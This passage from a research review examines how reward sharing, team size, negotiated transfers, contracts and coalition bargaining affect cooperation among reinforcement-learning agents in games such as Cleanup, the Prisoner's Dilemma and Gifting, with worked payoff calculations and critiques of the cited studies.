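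A lone agent reached 25.2% of that optimum, while a team of two reached 66.5%. About a third of all moves went astray through exploration or bad luck, so 66.5% is a good result. The lone agent's result is poor even allowing for this, since by a rough calculation an agent that knew the right policy but went astray equally often would have reached about 60%. The lone agent had failed to learn that visiting the switch was worthwhile, although it had nobody to exploit or share with. Teams of more than two brought diminishing returns. Their members also expected nearly the same reward from every action, a sign that they had not learned how the environment worked.

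In Cleanup, teams of two and four earned the most per member. The team of three did slightly worse because two of its members cleaned and only one picked. In the team of four, the two cleaners divided the river, one taking the upper half and the other the lower. In the team of six, three agents cleaned and three picked, and two of the cleaners worked in the same half. This is a better split than the four cleaners and two pickers that a team of six usually reached in the other two studies, so the exact division of labour varies somewhat between experiments.

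The third environment was Neural MMO, a large game world that Radke and colleagues set up for foraging. Agents need both food and water, found in different places, and earn a reward whenever they increase whichever they have less of. A lone agent stayed near the centre of the map, which had no food or water, and earned nothing. Teams of two, three and four did best, with some members fetching food and others water. In teams of five and nine, members often covered the same ground and got in one another's way.

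Crowding complicates the last two results, because the maps stayed the same size and at some point an extra agent lowers the average reward even if everyone has learned perfectly. In Cleanup, however, the fall from four members to six is a learning failure. If two cleaners can support four pickers with 600 apples each, a well-trained team of six could average 400, while a team of four with two pickers would average about 350 if each picked 700. There are no such figures for Neural MMO, and some of the decline beyond four members may come from crowding.

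### How equal the rewards were

A high average can hide large differences between agents, and Radke and colleagues therefore also measured equality. They used one minus the Gini index:

equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2 × N² × mean reward).

The sum counts each pair in both orders. The measure is 1 if all agents receive the same amount and falls towards 0 as one agent receives more of the total. Radke and colleagues report that both kinds of small team had high equality in Cleanup, always higher than that of the six individuals. In the 2023 study, the best combinations of weights also scored high.

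These scores have a flaw. Radke and colleagues calculated them from the rewards after sharing, so sharing raises the score whatever the agents do. A single team always scores 1, as they acknowledge. The approximate apple counts from the sharing-weights study show how much difference this makes:

| Division of labour in Cleanup | Equality of apples picked | Equality after sharing |
|---|---|---|
| One team of six, two pick 700 each | 0.33 | 1.00 |
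| Two teams of three, four pick 600 each, one cleaner per team | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Three teams of two, four pick 600 each, one team without a cleaner | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Full common interest is the least equal of the three when measured by apples picked, because two agents collect everything. If a payment system actually divides the apples, the second measure describes what each agent ends up with. If sharing is only a training signal, the pickers keep their apples, so the first measure is the right one.

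Neither column shows who does the work. According to Radke and colleagues, McKee and colleagues regarded specialization in Cleanup as harmful because it divides labour unequally. Radke and colleagues instead see it as agents learning useful roles. The unequal division may not matter for software agents, but it would in a team that included people, some of whom would spend all their time cleaning.

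### A dilemma or a learning problem

Six agents with full common interest face no social dilemma, since what is good for the group is good for each of them, so any shortfall from the optimum is a learning failure. This suggests a different reading of the results, in which small teams beat the whole population because they are easier to learn in, and their success is little evidence of how to overcome conflicting interests. The experiments without outsiders support this reading, because going from one agent to two helped a great deal even though no agent could gain at another's expense.

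This interpretation does not explain why the six individuals in Cleanup did much worse than any team. In that case, agents did benefit from free-riding. Small teams improved on individuals at least partly by giving cleaners a share of the apples, and they improved on the single team by making it easier for agents to see what their own work achieved. On this account, teams of two or three do best because they give cleaners a large enough share and keep the effects of each agent's work clear enough.

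Two errors may also have cancelled out. Agents with full common interest cleaned too much, and self-interest or a smaller team shifts the balance towards picking. That shift would help even if it did not make learning easier, but it would do harm in an environment where large teams did too little of the unrewarded work. The foraging and switch experiments show that small teams can help without it, but none of these studies separates the effect of the shift from that of easier learning in Cleanup.

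The test proposed for credit assignment, which compares one team with accurate individual credit to small teams with plain averaging, would also distinguish between the explanations here. If a single team of six with accurate credit learned to divide into two cleaners and four pickers and earned at least as much as three pairs, the advantage of small teams would be due to learning. If it still fell short, something else about small teams must help.

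A test that takes less compute would start with six agents that had already learned the good division of labor in small teams, switch them to full common interest and continue training. If they kept their jobs, the difficulty would lie in finding that division. If some of the pickers went back to cleaning, the population average would be too weak a signal even to maintain that division. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, researchers could fix all but one agent's policy and train the remaining agent for much longer. If it learned to defect on outsiders, the cooperation between teams would probably not survive better learning.

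All three studies come from one research group at the University of Waterloo and use agents that learn independently. Within each population, the teams were the same size and every agent had the same sharing weights. Real groups would rarely be so uniform. The *SocialJax* results from 2025 agree with the Waterloo results on the two extremes, individual and common reward, but neither confirm nor contradict the advantage of intermediate team sizes.

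The best team size may also depend heavily on the task. Cleanup has two jobs, and the foraging world has two resources to collect. Radke and colleagues suspect that teams of two to four did well in Neural MMO because of the number of resources and the number of jobs involved in gathering them. If so, a task with ten distinct jobs could favour larger teams, at least until the difficulty of assigning credit outweighed the benefit of filling every job.

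## Simulations in which agents set how much they share

In the Waterloo experiments, agents shared because Radke and colleagues had fixed their sharing weights before training. Agents with different owners would have to choose to share, and a self-interested agent loses whatever reward it gives away. It would do best if everyone else shared while it kept its own reward, so sharing is itself a social dilemma.

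How serious this is depends on whether the others react. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1, and suppose two agents each give the other a quarter of their reward, which is more than the sixth that makes cooperation pay. Then one of them stops giving. The following calculation does not come from any of the papers below:

| | Agent that stops giving | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Both give a quarter | 4 | 4 |
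| One stops, and behaviour stays the same | 5 | 3 |
| Both have adjusted their behaviour | 0.25 | 3.75 |

The agent gains at first because it keeps its own reward of 4 and still receives 1 from its partner. But the partner no longer receives a share of the agent's reward, so it learns to defect. The agent keeps cooperating because its quarter share of its partner's benefit is 1.25, while cooperating reduces its own reward by only 1. It ends up far worse off as a result. In a pair, withholding looks beneficial only if the agent judges the result before its partner has learned to defect.

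A sharing mechanism that works for two agents may fail for six. Suppose six agents can each give up 1 unit of reward to give every other agent 1 unit, and each keeps 40% of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other five. All six cooperate and get 4 each. If one agent stops both sharing and cooperating, the other five still gain slightly by cooperating, because each receives part of the rewards of four others. The agent that withdrew ends up with 6.8 and the rest with 2.64 each, even after every agent has adjusted. If a second agent also withdrew, the remaining four would stop cooperating.

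Researchers have let agents set or negotiate their transfers in several ways:

| Mechanism | Who decides | What moves between agents | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned weights | Each agent, every 96 episodes | Fractions of rewards, through common pots | Unchanged |
| Share trading | Both agents, who must agree | Equal fractions of each other's rewards | Unchanged |
| Learned incentives | The giver | Payments for particular actions | Rises |
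| Reward differences | A fixed rule | The gap between two agents' rewards | Unchanged in the two-player example, can rise in groups |
| Mixed losses | Each agent, by a fixed learning rule | Fractions of losses | Unchanged |

### Sharing weights that agents tune

*Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) gives each agent two policies. The fast policy chooses the agent's actions in the game Cleanup. Every 96 episodes, the slow policy takes the agent's sharing weights as input and either leaves them unchanged or moves 0.2 from one weight to another, for instance from the population to the agent itself. The slow policy learns from the agent's average reward after sharing. The fast policy does not receive the weights as input, so they affect it only through its rewards.

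Agents that tune their own weights will soon have unequal ones, and simple averaging then breaks budget balance. Radke and Tilbury therefore changed the formula. Each agent pays part of its reward into a team pot, with its team weight setting the fraction, and the members divide the pot in proportion to their team weights. A population pot works the same way:

learning reward = own weight × own reward
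+ (own team weight / sum of team weights) × team pot
+ (own population weight / sum of population weights) × population pot.

Suppose agent A puts all its weight on the team and earns nothing, while its teammate B puts half on the team and half on itself and earns 10:

| | Team weight | Earns | Keeps | Pays into the pot | Gets from the pot | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
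| B | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1.67 | 6.67 |

Together, the two end up with the 10 that B earned. Under the new formula, the total reward received always equals the total earned, because each agent's weights add up to one and each pot distributes everything it takes in.

In the 2023 experiment, six agents in three teams of two started with full common interest. They ended with a mean reward of about 320 over four runs, 21% more than the 264 earned by agents that kept full common interest throughout. Radke and Tilbury describe one run in which three agents cleaned and three picked until one cleaner switched to picking. This left two cleaners and four pickers, the division that had worked best with fixed weights.

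*Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025) reports a larger gain of 34.2% for the same starting point and team structure. The tuning agents earned slightly less than agents that always shared everything with their teammate, but their rewards were more equal. Tilbury and Radke then trained new agents with the learned weights held constant. These agents earned the most, slightly more than those with full sharing, and their rewards were also clearly more equal than under full sharing. A longer paper, *Adaptive Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams* (Tilbury and Radke, 2025), reports that tuning beat fixed full sharing in a second test world as well.

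It is less clear that the agents chose their weights well. The slow policy in the 2023 version had 21 possible settings and seven actions. It made about 3,300 decisions in a run, or about 23 for each combination of setting and action if it had tried them evenly. A fifth of its decisions were random, and five other agents were changing their weights at the same time. Agents that start from full common interest may also gain from almost any move away from it, since a fixed weight of 0.2 on own reward had already raised rewards by 33% in the earlier study. There is no comparison with a population whose weights drift at random. The success of the new agents suggests that the learned weights were good, but it does not show that the slow policy found them by learning.

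These agents could withhold reward, and under the formula some of them gain by doing so. For every tenth of its weight that an agent puts on the team, it gives up a tenth of its own reward and gets a tenth of the sharers' average reward, with each sharer counted according to its weight. In the example, that average is 3.33, so A gains by sharing because it earned nothing, while B loses because it could have kept 10. In Cleanup, cleaners should therefore want to share everything and pickers nothing, at least until the cleaners stop cleaning. If the highest earner withdraws, the average falls, and the next highest has more reason to withdraw too.

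The run that Radke and Tilbury describe shows a little of this, as the picker in one team kept somewhat more for itself than its cleaning teammate did. But sharing did not collapse, for at least two possible reasons. The slow policies may have learned that rewards fall when pickers keep too much, or they may have made too few decisions to learn that keeping everything increases their own reward. Longer training would help distinguish these explanations. The best result is not evidence on this point, because the new agents could not change their weights.

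### Trading shares in each other's rewards

In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) let agents trade shares in their future rewards, an idea borrowed from the stock market. Each agent starts out owning all of its own future rewards, and two agents can swap equal fractions so that each owns part of what the other earns. The budget balances because the shares in each reward always add up to 100%.

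Several versions were tested in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs equivalent to b = 2 and c = 1. Cooperation was in the agents' interest only if they kept at most two thirds of their own reward.

| Rule | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| No sharing | Both defect |
| Compulsory equal sharing | Both cooperate |
| Each agent chooses at every step, and rewards are shared only if both agree | Both defect |
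| Agents trade shares in blocks of 50% | Both cooperate, after a slow start |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 10% | Both cooperate |

The third rule fails because an agent can decide to keep its reward in the same step in which it defects. Traded shares, by contrast, last until both agents agree to trade them back. Once each agent owns half of the other's reward, cooperating is the better choice, and neither can undo the trade alone in order to defect and keep all of its reward.

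Two agents that both defect earn the same amount, so neither loses anything by swapping shares, and both also gain later, when they start to cooperate. If an agent refuses to trade, it keeps its full reward, but its partner continues to defect. A selfish agent with some patience therefore has no reason to refuse in this game. The agents that traded in blocks of 10% ended up with about 40% of their own rewards and 60% of each other's. They shared more than they needed to, since keeping 60% would have been enough.

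Kölle and colleagues tested two agents in Cleanup on a small map where one starts in the river and the other near the apples, so their prospects of earning reward differ. Before each episode, both agents name the fraction of their own reward they want to keep, in steps of 20%, and the higher number applies to both. If one names 40% and the other 80%, each keeps 80%. One agent learned to clean the river and the other to pick apples, and they earned a joint reward of about 11. Without sharing, their joint reward stayed very low.

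A picker has more to lose from this trade than a player of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it gives away part of a large reward for the same share of a small one. It can veto the trade by naming 100%. If the cleaner keeps cleaning out of habit, the veto benefits the picker until the cleaner learns to stop. Kölle and colleagues see no clear way for agents to exploit one another through the market, which seems right for the symmetric game but less so here. They also say it is unclear whether the reward of 11 was stable. They suggest adding a broker that sets prices, which would let a picker give up a smaller share in return for a larger one.

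### Gifts and learned incentives

An agent can also reward others for particular behaviour instead of sharing everything it earns. In the simplest version, called gifting, which Lupu and Precup studied in 2020, agents have an extra action that gives a reward to another agent. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) write in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that gifting can improve cooperation in some phases of training, but that ordinary reinforcement learning is badly suited to it.

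They explain why with a game called Escape Room. An agent that leaves through a door earns 10, but the door opens only while another agent pulls a lever, and the agent pulling it loses 1. Selfish learners never get out. If the first agent gives the second 2 for pulling the lever, the first nets 8 and the second nets 1. But the second agent needs many updates, usually spread over several episodes, before it responds to the gift. The first agent learns only from the rewards within one episode, which reflect the 2 it gave away but not the later change in the second agent's behavior.

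Yang and colleagues' method, LIO, makes the giver look further ahead. Each agent has a policy and, separately, an incentive function that sets a payment for each of the others, depending on what they did. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and receive rewards from the game and from one another.
2. Each agent updates its policy using everything it received.
3. The agents play another episode with the new policies.
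4. Each giver works out how its payments changed the others' updates, and how those updates changed its own reward from the game. It then adjusts its incentive function to increase that reward minus a charge for the payments.

Two LIO agents provably reach mutual cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if each can calculate exactly how the rewards it gives affect the other's learning. In experiments, LIO agents consistently found the best joint outcome in Escape Room and came close to the best division of labour in Cleanup. An agent that gives rewards must know or estimate the other agents' observations, actions and rewards, as well as how they learn.

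The budget does not balance during training. The recipient's policy learns from the gift as extra reward, but the charge affects only the giver's incentive function, and a separate setting determines the charge's weight. If the payments were real money, the giver would have to pay them in full.

Agents in LIO can always withhold reward, because their incentive functions can learn to give nothing. They are selfish and give only when they expect to earn more by it, so LIO is a stronger test of voluntary transfers than a simulation that starts with full common interest. But they look only one update ahead. In Yang and colleagues' equations, the estimated benefit of a transfer is proportional to the size of the recipient's learning step, while the cost is not. A giver whose partners learn slowly will therefore undervalue its transfers and may stop giving too soon.

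With more than two agents, the payers can also free-ride on one another. If one of three agents has to pull the lever, each of the other two would prefer that the other pay it to do so. The evidence for this is thin. When Kölle and colleagues ran Cleanup with three agents, no clear strategy emerged under LIO, while under share trading one agent learned to clean. With two agents, both methods had produced a cleaner and a picker. LIO's failure with three agents could also come from the settings they used for it.

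These payments can leave the gains very unequal, as the split of 8 and 1 shows. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) makes this criticism of gifting and related methods, which balance individual against collective returns but do not directly address fairness between agents. Its alternative adjusts the direction of learning when individual and collective goals conflict.

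### Payments when rewards change

A learned payment also depends on the scale of the rewards. If pulling the lever cost 10 and the door paid 100, the game would be essentially the same, but a payment of 2 would no longer persuade an agent to pull it. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when rewards grow, shrink or fluctuate during training.

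The DRIVE method replaces learned payments with a fixed exchange. An agent whose latest reward was at least as good as it expected reports that reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. The reporting agent then adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own reward.

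In the Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 5 and c = 1, an agent that defects on a cooperator reports 5. If the cooperator's recent average is −1, it replies with −6. The defector then gets 5 − 6 = −1 and the cooperator gets −1 + 6 = 5, so the two have swapped payoffs. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other agent does. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the differences by ten too, so the incentive to cooperate remains when rewards are rescaled.

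Altmann and colleagues compared the methods over 20 runs each in four games with 2 to 12 agents. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two involved collecting coins, and in the fourth, called Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. They changed the rewards according to four schedules. LIO kept its level of cooperation in the four-agent coin game but lost a significant part of it in the other games. DRIVE was largely unaffected, apart from brief dips when one of the schedules pushed rewards close to zero. These results count against training LIO once and leaving it running, but not against rewarding cooperation in general.

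DRIVE balances the budget in the two-player example but not in general. If one defector earns 5 and three exploited neighbours each average −1, every neighbour gains 6 but the defector loses only 6 in total, so the combined reward rises by 12. This may be harmless in a training signal, but a system of payments would need outside money to cover the difference.

An agent can cheat by defecting on a cooperator and taking no part in the exchange. It then keeps its 5, which beats the 4 it would earn by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent gains no stable advantage because it also loses the benefits of the exchange. This is plausible for two agents, since the exploited partner will eventually defect too, but less so in a group, where the others may go on cooperating among themselves, as in the example with six agents. Altmann and colleagues also acknowledge that false reports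 could undermine cooperation. The rule always uses the lowest difference, so one agent that invents a large negative number can penalize a neighbour that did nothing wrong. They analyse these cases theoretically, but the agents in their main experiments all followed the protocol.

### Sharing losses

In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), agents start out caring only about themselves and learn to take on part of one another's losses. Each agent divides its own loss among all the agents, including itself, in shares that add up to 100%, so the total loss stays the same. The shares that one agent takes on can add up to more than that. In one example, agent 1 ends up with 90% of its own loss, 30% of agent 2's and 50% of agent 3's, or 170% in all, and the other agents take on the rest of those losses.

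The aim is to lower the price of anarchy, which is the total loss in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss possible. It was 10/4 = 2.5 for the altruistic drivers stuck on their far roads in the earlier example. Calculating it requires knowing every equilibrium, which is infeasible in a large game, so Gemp and colleagues derive an upper limit that holds near the agents' current behaviour and that each agent can estimate from its own learning.

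In reinforcement learning, an agent following the resulting rule makes a small random change to its fractions and keeps the change for a random number of training steps. If its mixed loss rises during that time, it shifts its fractions in the opposite direction. Otherwise it restores their earlier values. The rule resembles win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy that pairs of learners settle on when they keep cooperating in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

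An agent that gives away reward makes a sacrifice, but one that gives away a loss of 10 shifts that loss to its neighbours. A selfish agent that could choose its fractions freely would therefore want to pass on as much of its loss as possible. D3C discourages this with a penalty proportional to −ln(fraction kept). The penalty is 0 for an agent that keeps its whole loss and 0.69 units for one that keeps half, and it grows without limit as the fraction kept approaches zero.

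Gemp and colleagues report better results for each agent and for the group in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in several simulated worlds and in a traffic network with Braess's paradox, where an extra road slows everyone down. They cite a theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite as ruling out any mechanism that is fully efficient, balanced, worth joining for every agent and stable against selfish deviations. D3C guarantees only balance and is designed to come close on the other three.

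As evidence that selfish agents would want to join, Gemp and colleagues show that each one does better with D3C than without it. But an agent might do better still by withdrawing while the others keep sharing. In the example with six agents, sharing raised everyone's reward from 0 to 4, but one agent could get 6.8 by withdrawing. Ruling this out requires comparing an agent that follows the rule with one that breaks it while the others still follow it. Gemp and colleagues show that their agents reach a Nash equilibrium in the traffic network, but they can guarantee this only under narrow conditions.

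### Putting a withholding agent into the group

The same comparison would answer many of the open questions about the other mechanisms. An experimenter could take six agents from Tilbury and Radke's tuned population, fix the sharing weights of five, and train the sixth for much longer to maximize what it receives after sharing. All six would keep adapting their behaviour in Cleanup. If the sixth agent still chose to share, the arrangement would hold without enforcement, at least against a single selfish member. If it kept everything and earned more, the 34.2% gain would depend on agents that had not yet learned to exploit the others' sharing.

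The result will probably depend on the job the sixth agent does. A cleaner has little to withhold. A picker in a group with three other pickers could perhaps keep all its apples without any change in the river, because the other pickers would still share with the cleaners. Repeating the experiment with one cleaner and one picker would show whether withholding backfires, as the calculation for pairs suggests, when no other picker shares with the cleaner.

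## Simulations in which agents form their own alliances

Agents that tuned their own sharing weights still belonged to teams that a designer had chosen. Agents that choose their own allies face further problems. Suppose any two of three identical agents can outvote the third and divide a reward of 1 between them. Nothing distinguishes one possible pair from another. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that majority voting among three has an empty core. This means that whichever pair forms, the agent left out can make one of its members a better offer. Identical agents therefore have to settle on who joins whom and then turn down better offers. Often they also have to trust each other, because an ally could take what its partner contributes and give nothing back.

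### Two players against a third

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied alliances in games with a fixed total reward. Players in these games can gain only at one another's expense, but two can still gain by working together against a third. Hughes and colleagues define an alliance dilemma as a social dilemma that two players face while the policies of all the others stay fixed.

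One of their examples, Matching, has three players, A, B and C, who each choose one of two actions, say heads or tails. If all three choose alike, each gets 1/3. Otherwise the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each. Suppose C always plays heads. A's payoffs are then:

| | B plays tails | B plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| A plays tails | 1/2 | 0 |
| A plays heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A and B would do best by both playing tails, which would leave C with nothing. But heads is never worse for A, and it is better whenever B might play heads. Unless A and B start out both playing tails, they learn to play heads, and C keeps a third of the reward.

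In Odd One Out, the player who chooses differently from the other two wins the whole reward. If C always plays heads, A and B could take turns playing tails and average 1/2 each. Even without taking turns, they would average 3/8 between them if each independently played tails a quarter of the time. Instead, both learned to play tails every time, so C won every round.

Hughes and colleagues drew 1,000 symmetric three-player games at random and found alliance dilemmas in 54% of them. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, explains this figure. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 define each game. They are the rewards a player gets for being the only one to choose the first action and for being the only one to choose the second. A dilemma arises when standing apart from the others is always good (both numbers are above 1/3) or always bad (both are below 1/3). The probability of this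 is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%. The percentage depends on how the researchers drew the games, so it is not an estimate of how often such dilemmas occur elsewhere.

### Contracts between two agents

The main experiment used a game called Gifting. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. The player with the most chips at the end wins a reward of 1, and players who tie for first place share it. If everyone discards everything, all three tie at zero chips and get 1/3 each.

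Suppose C discards all its chips, and A and B each have one chip left to give or discard. A's payoffs are:

| | B gives | B discards |
|---|---|---|
| A gives | 1/2 | 0 |
| A discards | 1 | 1/3 |

Two of the three players, A and B, face a Prisoner's Dilemma. When all three were independent learners, they quickly learned to discard everything rather than give any of it away. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a program that copied another player's giving, the player it copied learned to give, and the two shared the win. The learners could respond to a reliable partner but did not become reliable on their own.

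Hughes and colleagues then let agents sign contracts. At every step, each agent can name a partner, an action it wants from that partner and an action it promises in return. If two agents make matching offers, the program binds them to the contract by blocking any other action. An agent learns both its moves and its contract offers from its reward in the game.

When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, those two swapped chips and got 1/2 each, while the third got nothing. When all three could sign, they competed for a place in the pair, and their rewards fluctuated during training. Agents that signed more contracts also finished with more chips, as expected, since agents receive chips when they contract to exchange gifts.

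Contracts did not make the group as a whole better off. The winners always share a total of 1, so three equally skilled agents average 1/3 over many games with or without contracts. Hughes and colleagues compare the number of chips exchanged, which is zero until agents can sign contracts, to a country's economic output. They warn that the model is only a toy. The comparison is also flawed because chips have no value in themselves, so exchanging more of them changes who wins but not how much there is to win. In their later overview *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*, Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) call the alliances beneficial, but they benefit only their members.

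A program that blocks forbidden actions is a very strong form of enforcement. In a second version, agents could break their contracts, but an agent that failed to keep its promise within six steps lost 1 point of reward. This penalty is enough to deter cheating, because failing to return one chip gains an agent at most 1/2, by turning a shared win into an outright one.

Agents still needed help learning to sign contracts. Early in training they act almost at random, so they break most contracts and learn that signing leads to punishment. Hughes and colleagues therefore made agents propose randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents first signed contracts to discard chips, and later signed contracts to exchange them. They eventually formed winning pairs, but gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because some agents broke their promises.

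### Commitments that need everyone's consent

A contract between two agents can harm a third that never agreed to it. The method that Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* requires everyone's consent. Each step of the game has three stages:

1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
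3. If all agents commit, they carry out the plan. If even one refuses, all of them choose their actions freely.

Agents learn what to propose, when to commit and how to act when there is no agreement. Unlike ordinary independent learners, they also estimate how their proposals affect whether the others commit.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, while standard independent learners defected. Without a joint commitment, the trained agents defected too, so their cooperation depended on the commitment procedure.

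Zhu and colleagues also tested groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents in a public goods game that multiplied contributions by 1.5. More than 99% of joint proposals received unanimous agreement, and most agents learned to contribute. If all ten agents in a group contribute 1, each gets back 1.5. An agent cannot free-ride by refusing, because its refusal also cancels the others' commitments. In the earlier example of a team of fifteen, by contrast, a member gained by leaving because the other fourteen continued to contribute.

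The drawback of this protection is that any agent can block an agreement among all the others by always refusing. The rule also can't be used to form an alliance against another agent. In Gifting, for example, the third player would refuse any plan that left it with nothing.

The public goods results come from a version with an extra training term that discourages agents from proposing agreements that would leave anyone worse off than having no agreement. Agents can still refuse proposals, but the term builds some concern for others into the proposals they make, so it is unclear how well purely selfish proposals would work in groups of ten.

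Another experiment tested turn-taking. In each round, one of two agents could gain 2 if the other accepted a loss of 1, and otherwise both got nothing. A one-round agreement could not benefit both agents. When agents could commit several rounds ahead, they learned to alternate and averaged 0.5 each per round. The learners in Odd One Out also needed to take turns, but they had no way to commit to doing so.

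### Bargaining over members and shares

Allies in Gifting exchange chips one for one and split the win equally, so they do not bargain over their shares. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) adds bargaining over shares. Each of five agents has a weight, usually around 6, and a coalition succeeds if its members' weights add up to at least 15. The first successful coalition receives the whole reward.

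In the version called Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent proposes a coalition and a division of the reward. If every proposed member accepts, the game ends. If anyone declines, either another randomly chosen agent makes a proposal or the game ends and no one gets anything. Agents trained on 500,000 games with varying weights, and each learned only from its own reward.

An agent's bargaining power depends on which coalitions need it to win, rather than directly on its weight. Bachrach and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament in which three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties have a majority, so the Shapley value gives each a third. In most games, the learners' average shares were close to the Shapley value. When some agents had much more power than others, the stronger agents still got more, but the division was more equal than the Shapley value predicted.

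Two further tests helped explain the difference. A small neural network trained on the correct answers learned to calculate the Shapley value accurately, so the calculation was not too hard. Bachrach and colleagues then showed the bargaining agents everyone's Shapley value, and the agents' shares still deviated from it in the same way. The cause must therefore lie in the bargaining rules or in how the agents learned.

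An example that Bachrach and colleagues worked out by hand suggests that learning matters more. Two agents have weights of 0.4, three have weights of 0.2, and a coalition needs a total of 1. These are the average shares for each agent when the game has a fixed number of rounds:

| | Agent with weight 0.4 | Agent with weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30% | 13.3% |
| Nash equilibrium | 31.5% | 12.4% |

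In this example, perfect bargainers would divide the reward slightly less equally than the Shapley value does, whereas the learners tended to divide it more equally. A single example with slightly different rules is not conclusive, but it gives no reason to think that the bargaining rules favour weak agents.

The trained agents also did better than simple bargaining programs. On average they received 20.3% of the reward, compared with 17.8% for a program that calculated fair shares in proportion to weight and 18.5% for one that used Shapley values. The 20.3% cannot be exactly right as an average over all five positions, since five agents sharing one reward average at most 20%. The comparison also favors the learners, because the programs accepted an offer equal to their calculated share only half the time. Bachrach and colleagues acknowledge that better programs could beat their agents.

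In a second version, agents walk around a grid and form a coalition by standing in the same coloured area, each demanding a share of the reward. The agent with the greatest weight received less the farther it started from the nearest area, because the others could agree before it arrived. Its Shapley value stayed the same, since that value depends only on which coalitions can succeed.

### Alliances without contracts

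*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, studies agents that must maintain their alliances without enforcement. Its method varies how much reward the agents share from one training episode to the next, and the agents share no reward when they are tested.

At the start of each training episode, the program divides the agents at random into groups, some of which may contain only one agent. It then gives each agent random weights on the rewards of its group's members, including itself, and scales them to add up to one. These weights form a sharing matrix with one row for each agent. For a group of two, it might look like this:

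| | Weight on A's reward | Weight on B's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If A earns 4 and B earns nothing, A learns from a reward of 3 and B from a reward of 2.

Agents see the matrix with random errors added. The likely size of the error varies by agent and entry, and agents know how unreliable their own information is. Agent A may therefore know that agent B shares its rewards while B has little idea whether A does. In that case B can learn more from A's behaviour than from its own copy of the matrix. Baker expected this to teach agents to respond to how others treated them.

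In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that had trained only on their own rewards defected. Agents that had trained with uncertain sharing cooperated with one another in the test, but defected against a program that always defected. This reciprocity never appeared when group members fully shared their rewards in training and knew exactly who their partners were. An agent with that knowledge can always help its partners and never help anyone else, so it has no reason to pay attention to what others do. Reciprocity also did not appear when both agents saw the same errors.

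Agents had more trouble learning from games between others. In one test, an agent cooperated with a partner for a few rounds, then watched that partner play against a third agent that always defected. Afterwards, it cooperated more with the partner than with the defector, by up to 60% in some runs, but only if its training had included many games against older versions of the agents. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a sharper rule among ten agents. An agent always cooperated with partners whose reputation score was above −0.3 and defected against those below −0.6. These agents had a separate module for assigning reputations, whereas Baker's agents had to track them in a general memory.

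### Finding a partner and sharing food

Baker tested alliances in a game called Prisoner's Buddy. In each round, five agents each choose another agent or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Before each scored round, the agents can make several unscored choices, which gives them a chance to pair up.

Selfish learners formed no pairs and earned nothing. If all five agents choose partners at random, only a quarter of choices are returned, so a choice loses 1 on average. An agent does better by choosing than by sitting out only if its choice has at least an even chance of being returned. Agents that had trained with uncertain sharing did form pairs, and many of these pairs lasted almost the whole episode.

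In Baker's account of the temptation to leave a pair, A and B are partners and E persuades A to switch. If B still chooses A, A gets 2 from its new partnership and 1 from B, for a total of 3 instead of the usual 2. But A would also get 3 by staying with B if E chose it anyway. A therefore gains by switching only if E would not choose A without expecting the switch. This makes it a weaker test of loyalty than the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always earns a higher reward in the current round.

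The second game, Oasis, takes place in a simulated physical world with three agents. Each loses 1 point of health per step, and the food supply restores between 2.1 and 2.7 points in total, enough for two agents but not three. Agents can attack one another. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it survives. If it dies, it loses 100 in reward and is out of play for 100 steps.

Selfish agents died often, with deaths spread fairly evenly among them. When agents were trained with uncertain sharing, total deaths fell and average reward rose, but one agent accounted for up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Two agents had formed an alliance and mostly kept the third away from the food.

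These alliances still had room to improve, since agents trained in fixed teams of two against one controlled the food more reliably and earned more. Training was also slow, with 1,000 iterations in Oasis taking about 3.8 million episodes.

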